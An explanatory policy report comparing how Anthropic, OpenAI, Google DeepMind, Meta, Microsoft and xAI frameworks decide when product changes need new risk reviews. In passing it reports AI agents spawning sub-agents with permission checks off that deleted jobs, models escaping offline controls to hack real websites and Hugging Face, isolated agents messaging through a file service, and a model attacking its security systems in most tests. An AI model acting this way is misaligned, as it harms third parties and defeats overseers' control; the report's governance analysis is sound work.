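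This duty comes closer than anything else in version 3 to covering product changes. For example, if a Risk Report relied on a sandbox with no network access and a product team then opened the network, Anthropic would have to report the change if it was noteworthy, even if it hadn't trained a new model. But the duty applies only to safeguards that a report describes. The February report's headings on protection against known biological and chemical weapons include real-time classifiers, monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and security for model weights, but not the approval prompts in Claude Code. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish an assessment before such a change, so the public may read about it months after users have the new version.

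Anthropic sometimes publishes sooner than it has to. After launching Claude Fable 5, it retrained the classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests so that it would block fewer harmless ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic consulted outside experts and checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful content and research that could be used for good or harm. The line between a model and a product can also be unclear. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 with broader classifiers around them, yet Anthropic released it as a separate model.

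### What went with the six-month rule

Anthropic's policy no longer ties new capability tests directly to scaffold improvements. Version 2 required a full assessment once six months of enhancements had built up. Under the current policy, a Risk Report must include evaluations of each model it covers, but Anthropic doesn't have to run them again for the report. In February, Anthropic noted that its discussion of capabilities often drew heavily on system cards, which it publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic could therefore test a model at launch, give it memory and sub-agents over the next five months, and then publish a Risk Report based on the launch results.

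In return, readers get regular public reports that cover much more than capability. Anthropic now has to explain a change to a classifier or to who has access if it matters to the level of risk, even if it would never affect a test score. Staff are also less likely to rush their testing to meet a deadline, which was Anthropic's complaint about the three-month cycle. Version 2's six-month tests already offered that benefit, though, and the company could have kept them and added the reports.

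Version 3 also changed the consequences of a review. Under version 2, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 3, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and the company explains in the report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund value the added transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

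Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't requested a review of the August report. METR did review one section, with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Deployment in the August 2026 report

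Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of incidents in which models with internet access attacked real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes tests by AISI in late July in which evaluators deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off their usual safeguards. Ten of 122 runs led to unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. The tests took place after the report's coverage date, so the company acted on new evidence without waiting for the next report.

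The report also describes an internal incident that resembles two of the coding assistant's product changes. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Neither the main agent nor the sub-agents were monitored, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this. The danger came from the agent's instructions, permissions and access, and the release of a new model would not have triggered a review of any of them.

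Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published outside the Risk Report cycle, announced wider monitoring of the company's internal agents and work on controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Published accounts suggest that the August report says less about new features for customers. According to ai.rud.is, it covers Anthropic's defences against competitors who try to copy Fable 5 by training on its output, and a bug that weakened one of those defences for a few days on one product. It also covers a plan to keep customer data for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web mentions a separate assessment of memory, background execution or permission defaults in Claude's products. The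 policy didn't require one, though the 186-page report may include one that these two accounts omit.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

The most serious lapse in the August report involved people whom Anthropic paid, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access in that period and produced around 133 million exchanges.

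The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the dangerous requests never reached a reviewer. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. According to The Next Web, many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, which gave them more freedom than rating a fixed set of answers would have.

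After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safeguard tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and help with a weapon would take many exchanges over weeks. The search is reasonable evidence for that, but it depends on Sonnet 5's judgment, since staff didn't read the transcripts it didn't mark.

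Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 during those eleven months and published a system card for each, but neither release led anyone to find the problem. Testing a model's knowledge of biology doesn't reveal whether a classifier is running on a contractor's account. The six-month rule was in force for about nine of those months, but it didn't help either, because it required an assessment of capabilities.

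Anthropic missed the gap even in its broader review in February 2026. It later acknowledged that it hadn't considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it changed its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" and warned that similar unknown problems were more likely. Mowshowitz describes one such problem, in which models in Anthropic's own evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review of past runs, which it began after incidents at OpenAI.

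A rule requiring a review of every product change might also have missed the contractor gap. The flag had been in place since the classifiers launched, so there may have been no later change to review. A simpler check would have been more likely to find the gap: trying every route to the model, including the contractors' platform, with a test request that the classifiers should block.

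## What triggers a new review under OpenAI's frameworks?

Under OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a product change can require a new review even if the model stays the same. Section 3.2 explicitly mentions "significant new features", whereas Anthropic's policy has never listed a feature launch as a trigger. OpenAI must also finish the review before the launch, while Anthropic can report a changed safeguard months afterwards. But OpenAI decides for itself which features are significant, and it doesn't have to tell the public when it decides that one isn't.

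Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has separate rules for changes made after a model's release.

### What section 3.2 covers

OpenAI's framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks at that threshold. Because the rule covers deployments rather than models, the same model can need a second review when OpenAI offers it in a different way. The "plausible chance" condition is easy to meet, but the exemption is broad. For example, if OpenAI has already rated a model High in cybersecurity and has suitable safeguards in place, a feature that makes the model somewhat better at hacking needs no new review unless it might raise the model to the Critical level or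 undermine those safeguards.

OpenAI then gives four examples. The simplest is every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, however small the improvement.

Another trigger is any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. An agentic system includes a scaffold, so a new scaffold around an old model could qualify. But the combined system would have to go well beyond what existing systems can do, and the text doesn't specify whether those are OpenAI's own systems or everyone's.

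The example closest to an ordinary product update is a significant change in the "deployment conditions" of an existing model. OpenAI mentions letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. Such a change counts only if it also makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI may have had very large feature changes in mind, since it lists them alongside releasing weights, which lets anyone who has the weights remove the model's refusals and run it without OpenAI's monitoring.

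The last example is an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This is somewhat circular, because the clause applies only if there is an unexpected gain, and OpenAI may need to test the update to discover one.

### The two reports and the Safety Advisory Group

Once a deployment falls under the framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it chose in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the system has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

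If the system has crossed a threshold, OpenAI also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each one to safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then ask for more evidence, or it can recommend the launch, stronger safeguards, or different conditions. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those from earlier launches.

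The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final launch decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The group makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework applies, but the text doesn't specify who must bring such cases to it. If a product team thinks a new permission default is obviously minor, the group might never hear about it. Any employee can report a possible violation, which provides some protection.

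It may also be harder now to tell who should spot a borderline feature. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to run evaluations and report regularly to the group. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that the work is divided by subject, and a memory feature or a permission setting doesn't clearly belong to any of these subjects.

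### The coding assistant under section 3.2

Suppose the coding assistant runs on a model that OpenAI has rated below High in every category. OpenAI has a Capabilities Report for the model but may have no Safeguards Report. Adding the web tool or the sub-agents would trigger a review if it gave the system a plausible chance of reaching High. OpenAI tests models with the best scaffolds available, so it could often argue that its earlier results already accounted for these additions. The new permission default probably wouldn't trigger a review, since it would barely change a test score.

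If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards that OpenAI cited in its Safeguards Report matter much more. An appendix to the framework lists measures that OpenAI might rely on to contain a model that takes harmful actions on its own, including limited internet access, limited "persistence or state", and a system that requires human approval for an agent's actions. The web tool would remove the limit on internet access, memory would loosen the limit on persistence, and the new default would end required approval. If the report relied on any of these measures, the corresponding product change could make the report inapplicable, even if the assistant became no more capable.

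Section 3.2 can therefore apply to changes in exposure and safeguards that a trigger based on model capability would miss. But the appendix only gives examples. If a report relied entirely on a second AI to monitor the agent, OpenAI could remove the approval prompts without affecting the report's argument. OpenAI can also redact or summarise the safeguard information it publishes, so outsiders may be unable to tell which product settings the argument depends on.

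OpenAI has documented at least one product launch that didn't involve a new model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. The card's change log entry doesn't mention section 3.2, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI considered the appendix required or voluntary.

### Limits of the clause

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, an event has to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also fall into one of three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A web tool that let attackers steal private code from a few hundred customers would be a serious security failure, but that alone wouldn't bring the tool under the framework. OpenAI removed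 persuasion from the framework in 2025, so a memory feature that made an assistant more manipulative would also fall outside it.

Within those categories, OpenAI decides what counts as plausible, substantial, significant or reasonably applicable. The clause sets no numerical threshold for any of these terms and no deadline for repeating tests. If the company added one small feature a month for a year, none of them significant by itself, it could decide that the combined change had made an old report inapplicable, but nothing in the text requires it to add up the changes. Anthropic's former six-month rule would have required a new assessment of the accumulated improvements.

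Another gap concerns research that OpenAI doesn't regard as deployment. In July 2026, during an internal hacking evaluation, a research model got around controls meant to keep it offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents meant to be isolated from one another used an internal file service to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model, which was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The rule for models released outside the company therefore didn't apply. Section 3.2 lets OpenAI review a model during development if the company forecasts a severe risk, but OpenAI chooses the checkpoint.

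OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for deployment only for "major deployments". It keeps an internal record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions, and staff can request summaries of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. But the company doesn't have to publish a decision that a feature falls outside section 3.2. If it publishes nothing about a feature, outsiders can't tell whether the group decided the feature was outside that section, the group never heard about it, or OpenAI reviewed it but didn't consider it a major deployment.

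### The Frontier Governance Framework

The newer document, published on 28 May, explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a wider range of harm, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. For manipulation, OpenAI thinks measures around the model, such as monitoring after release, may work better than tests before release. But the document applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on how much computation was used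 in training.

OpenAI records its assessment of each model in a Model Report. Some of its rules for revisiting an assessment are more binding than others.

| Event | OpenAI's commitment | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has materially weakened | It "will" update the Model Report "as appropriate", after assessing the risks | Those subject to the EU AI Act |
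| Six months pass | It "will" decide whether to update the Model Report | Its most capable frontier models |
| OpenAI releases an updated model, or suspects a material change in risk | It "may" run lighter evaluations | Those it chooses to test |

OpenAI gives three examples of how its basis for accepting the risks "could" weaken: further training after the main run, a serious incident, and a material increase in risk from a model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems". The third covers some product changes directly. If OpenAI connected the coding assistant to its own production servers and found that this materially raised the risk, it would have to assess the risk and update the report as appropriate. The rule sets no deadline, so OpenAI could do this after making the connection.

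The six-monthly decision is a weak backstop. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if any one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

The first exception depends only on capability. If an assistant gained access to customers' email without becoming more capable, OpenAI could skip the six-monthly update, even though a successful attack could now do more damage. The rule on weakened assessments might still apply, but only if OpenAI recognised that the risk had grown. The second exception could apply often, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But customers may keep using an older model, with its added features, after a stronger one replaces it as the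 top model.

OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This requirement is less prominent but could be more useful. If OpenAI wrote down that its justification assumed a person would approve every command, a product team would have a clear warning before changing that default. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish those conditions.

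The division between the two frameworks may also matter legally. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for SB 53, but the clause on "significant new features" is in the Preparedness Framework. If only the designated framework counts under the law, the stricter rule for product changes is voluntary. However, OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices, so a regulator might try to rely on both.

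### Critical capability and the missing revision

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. The Preparedness Framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model can reach Critical capability in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

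On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework.

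OpenAI released Astra before publishing any revision of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and repeated the wording of the 2025 definition. The post linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

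OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so that version's wording of section 3.2 still seems to be in force. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

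OpenAI thus missed its own expectation, and whether it also broke the instruction to halt is debatable. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI could argue that it only had to halt until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it described Astra's safeguards before release. However, the 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, had already pointed out that the framework did not specify responses to Critical thresholds. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

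### Product changes after Astra

Astra is already rated Critical for cybersecurity, the framework's highest threshold, so a new feature can't bring it to a higher one. Under section 3.2, the need for a new review of its hacking risks now depends mainly on whether a feature undermines the existing reports, especially the one on safeguards.

Many of those safeguards are part of the product. OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users and runs a monitor whenever the model uses tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. A task paused in the API, the interface for outside developers, stops. OpenAI plans to adjust these measures to reduce unnecessary interruptions and widen access. Each adjustment could change the risk without any new training, and OpenAI would have to judge whether the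 adjustment was large enough to need a review.

OpenAI has evidence that such measures matter. It tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face breach, that the production safeguards of the time would have prevented it, so the breach seems to have depended heavily on the system around the model.

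In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that ties reviews more closely to the setting in which a model is used. The company divides a model's use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A model that leaves the research sandbox for internal use can gain access to the internet, the company's chat messages and its source code, and that move can trigger a review even without further training. But after public release, adding memory or loosening default permissions doesn't move a model to another stage, so whether it gets a new review depends on what OpenAI considers significant under section 3.2.

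## What triggers a new review under Google DeepMind's framework?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeats its full severe-risk tests mainly when a new version of a model is markedly more capable than the last one it tested. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause on "significant new features". The check on whether to repeat the tests normally follows a post-training run, meaning further training after the main run. If Google adds memory or a web tool without such a run, nothing in the procedure prompts the check. Some looser clauses could still lead to a review, mostly for models that have already reached one of the framework's thresholds.

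The current version of the framework appears to be 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest version in late July, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

### The assessment before a first release

The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the use of AI to speed up or automate AI research. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. The two so far cover weapons of mass destruction and models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might undermine human control.

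Google must complete a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities that matter in Google's threat scenarios. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level to give itself time to respond before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches neither a Critical nor a Tracked level, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If it reaches either, Google must judge whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. At a Critical level, Google also needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is now acceptable.

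The glossary defines a frontier model as one whose general abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. An external deployment is the release of a model to anyone outside Google. A new product built on a released model is therefore not a new model, and it is unclear whether it counts as a new deployment.

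A footnote lets Google skip the assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a few trusted testers access. But someone in Google's governance structure must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. For a Critical level, that decision also requires a safety case. This exemption is more explicit than Anthropic's policy, which left room for a dispute over whether early access for launch partners counted as a public deployment. However, Google gives no maximum number of testers.

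### When a later version needs another assessment

A later version of a released model needs another critical capability assessment if Google decides it is a "substantial modification". To qualify, the version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A large improvement in translation, for example, would probably meet only the first condition.

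When Google completes a post-training run, staff carry out a material capability change assessment on various checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. They consider where each checkpoint came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model remains below the thresholds.

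Staff compare each version with the last fully assessed checkpoint, so small gains add up. If that checkpoint scored 60% on a coding benchmark and each of five later updates added three points, the fifth update would count as a 15-point gain. OpenAI's clause on new features has no such baseline, but Google's baseline only helps with changes that lead to a new checkpoint.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison made under version 3.0 of the framework. Google ran its full biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and outside testers also worked with an earlier version. General capability tests then showed no "material capability change" in the final version, so Google relied on the earlier results. As a precaution, it ran a few more tests on the final version and found no reason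 to repeat the full set.

That seems sensible for late adjustments to a model, but much can depend on the word "material", for which Google gives no number. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Even a modest gain might matter when a model is that close to a Critical level.

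### A product change without new training

Suppose the coding assistant runs on a Gemini model that Google has fully assessed and found to be below every threshold. If Google then makes all five product changes in the scaffold, it does no post-training run and produces no new checkpoint to compare with the old one, so nothing triggers the material capability change assessment.

Google could still choose to run a review after a scaffolding change. According to the glossary, these assessments "typically" follow post-training runs, so they could also happen at other times. But most of the listed evidence wouldn't help, because a scaffold doesn't change a model's origin or size. Benchmark scores could rise, but only if staff ran the benchmarks with the new tools attached.

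Whether a feature gets checked could also depend on how Google builds it. If engineers want the assistant to keep better notes between sessions, they could train the model to write them or change the prompt that asks for them. Of the two, only training would lead to a check under the framework, even if users ended up with equally capable assistants.

The two-part test also handles weakened safeguards poorly, because both parts refer to an increase in capability. Removing an approval prompt could undermine Google's reasons for accepting a risk, but it wouldn't meet the test because the model would be no more capable. OpenAI's clause on deployment conditions could cover such a change.

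### Clauses that could still cover a product change

Google says it manages risk "both before and after deployment", though only "as appropriate". It also considers affordances (what a system has the means to do in its setting) in the first stage of its process, when it works out which kinds of risk deserve attention. That could lead staff to study the dangers of background agents in general, but Google doesn't commit to assessing each new affordance before launch.

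Affordances matter more once a model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment. Google lists "limiting affordances" as one of the safeguards for such models. If Google had accepted a model's risk partly because the model couldn't reach the internet, adding a web tool would remove part of the justification. Staff would have good reason to revisit the assessment, although the framework doesn't expressly require them to do so before adding the tool.

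Google also relies on post-market monitoring, or watching for misuse and incidents after release. It may update its safeguards, its assessment of the remaining risk or its safety case based on what it learns, and material updates to a safety case must go to the "appropriate governance function". Monitoring can reveal problems that no test anticipated, but only after people have started using the feature, and a rare, very severe misuse might come with little warning.

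The clause that could most plausibly trigger a review of a product change requires approval before deployment. Once a model has reached a threshold, external deployments may take place only after Google's governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google can consider each deployment's scope, since a small private one may pose much less risk than a large public one. The text supports two readings of whether moving a model from a chat app into an always-on agent needs approval when there is no new training. The move needs approval if it counts as another external deployment, but not if "model release" covers only the first time outsiders get the model. The clause doesn't cover models that are below every threshold.

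### Use inside Google

The framework comes closest to a use-based trigger in its rules for Google's own staff. A high-risk internal deployment is one that could enable a severe threat scenario, such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or to automate AI research. If the model has reached a Critical level for AI research or the Tracked level for stealth, Google must review the remaining risk before such a deployment. For example, if engineers had been using one of these models to answer questions about code and then wanted it to rewrite the company's access controls, the new use could require a review even though the model was the same.

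Version 3.0 applied a similar rule to "large scale" internal deployments. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that models able to speed up AI research could pose risks inside the company, partly because developers would probably build them into their own work. Version 3.1 replaced the scale criterion with one based on how dangerous the use is. This works better for product changes, since a single agent controlling security systems could do more damage than thousands of copies summarising documents.

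The first Critical level for AI research also depends on use. A model reaches this level if it "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google expects such acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". An old model could therefore reach this level if Google built a better research scaffold around it. To detect that, Google can use information about its own rate of progress as well as test scores. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts of the work were becoming automated.

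For models at the Tracked level for stealth, Google also promises to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk. These assessments could detect the effects of a new scaffold or looser permissions without another training run. But the framework doesn't specify how often Google must do them, and they don't cover misuse by customers.

### From regular tests to "substantial modification"

Google DeepMind once had a testing schedule much like Anthropic's. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It later replaced that schedule in stages.

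| Version | Published | What calls for another assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | "Regular" testing of the most powerful models, plus tests of any that may show an exceptional jump |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
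| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same kind of increase, if it could also undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |

The numerical schedule may never have taken full effect. Google planned to implement version 1.0 by early 2025, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the numbers that February. The company still intended to test its strongest models regularly, but no longer stated how often.

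Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) made the main shift from regular testing to testing prompted by capability changes. Google would reassess a later version of a model if that version had gained enough capability, until the company retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Version 3.1 introduced the phrase "substantial modification".

Version 3.1 also narrowed the rule. Version 3.0 required another risk assessment after any material increase in performance, and gave the possible effect on Google's justification as the reason. Version 3.1 made that possible effect a second condition. Version 3.0 also gave the end of a pre-training or post-training run as an example of when Google might check for new capabilities, while version 3.1 mentions only post-training runs. A capability check after a major product launch would have fitted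 the earlier wording more easily.

Google also weakened its commitment to revisit safeguards. Under version 2.0 of the framework, it "will" update a safety case after deployment through further adversarial testing and revised threat models. Since version 3.0, it "may" do so in response to monitoring.

Without a schedule, the alert thresholds are harder to interpret. They are meant to warn Google that a model could reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. In version 1.0, that meant leaving a margin for a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 sets no date for the next assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much improvement the margin has to cover. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is faster than it expected, but a gain from scaffolding could go unnoticed if no one reruns the tests.

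### Who decides, and what the public learns

Google doesn't identify the people who decide whether a change is material or a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions but criticises the governance section as thin. That section doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also says it will involve outside experts "as needed", without specifying when.

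Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has apparently decided not to write a separate framework for legal compliance. According to the post, this at least spares readers from having to work out which of two documents governs a new version of a model.

Google makes no general promise to publish its decisions about substantial modifications. It aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a Critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A product change that Google considered and judged harmless would not meet those conditions.

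## What do other developers' frameworks say, and how would each treat the same product update?

Nine other developers have published frameworks, but only a few clearly cover product changes. Meta lists new tools and scaffolding among the reasons for publishing a new risk report. NVIDIA can require a higher level of approval for a product that stops asking users before it acts. At the other developers, a product change usually leads to a new assessment only if a scheduled test catches it or someone at the company decides it matters.

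METR compared twelve policies in December 2025 and found rules on when to evaluate in all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. xAI's June 2026 framework now includes a yearly assessment. NVIDIA's document, in effect since August 2025, has a rule for repeating assessments but gives no interval, which may be why METR did not count it. That leaves only Cohere without such rules. Meta and Microsoft have also replaced the versions that METR quoted.

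### Tests on a schedule

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's newer document, requires a "leading indicator assessment" of each model it covers at least every six months, a rule much like the one Anthropic dropped. The assessment measures progress from "fine-tuning and tooling" after the main training run. Staff use hard benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning, tool use and software engineering. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room to measure improvement.

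Microsoft then tests a model that shows frontier capabilities more deeply for specific dangerous abilities. It repeats that assessment if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". A risk profile is broader than a capability, so the phrase could cover a loosened permission. But both of Microsoft's examples concern fine-tuning. The deeper assessment also mostly measures what a model can do, so a new permission default might not affect the result.

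The scope of Microsoft's framework is also narrow for a company that sells products built on other developers' models. It covers models that fall under frontier AI laws, and models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computation used for the base model. If another company had used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model, Microsoft would have to use more than 10^25 operations to fine-tune it to meet that test. Building a scaffold involves no fine-tuning, so it does not count towards the total. Microsoft reviews other AI systems under a separate, company-wide programme.

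Naver, a South Korean internet company, has the shortest interval between evaluations. METR quotes Naver's goal of evaluating AI systems for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver treats computation as an indicator of performance, so a better scaffold might not trigger an early test. The quarterly test would still be due, though Naver describes it as a goal rather than a firm commitment.

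xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) promises a full assessment only once a year, so a feature launched the day after one assessment could wait almost twelve months for the next. The framework borrows much of its language from the EU's Code of Practice, which asks companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

xAI's 2026 framework also makes it harder to tell what a bad result would be, because it doesn't repeat the two numerical limits for deployment in the previous version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Under those limits, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure.

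### Tools, scaffolding and integrations

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced the company's current framework on 8 April 2026. In the older version that METR quoted, Meta described tests on an early checkpoint, followed by more tests if the model performed well enough. Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" when it releases a new model, an update that used substantially more computation, or an existing model with significant changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities. Its examples of such changes include "new tools, scaffolding, or workflows", such as automated research, code execution and agent scaffolding.

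Meta doesn't require a new report for smaller changes. It presumes that a model with "non-material" scaffolding or tools has the same risk rating as the underlying model, and it keeps at least equivalent safeguards. This presumption is reasonable for a minor edit to a prompt. But Meta might not know whether a scaffold is material until someone tests it, and the presumption gives staff a reason not to test.

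Meta's rule for trials is useful because product teams often give a feature to a small share of users first. Before such a trial, Meta will run a preliminary assessment if the new version is "reasonably likely to be more capable" than earlier ones in the areas of catastrophic risk. If the assessment reveals materially higher risk, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before going ahead. Meta can publish its report later, because it promises the report only "in a timely manner" in connection with the release.

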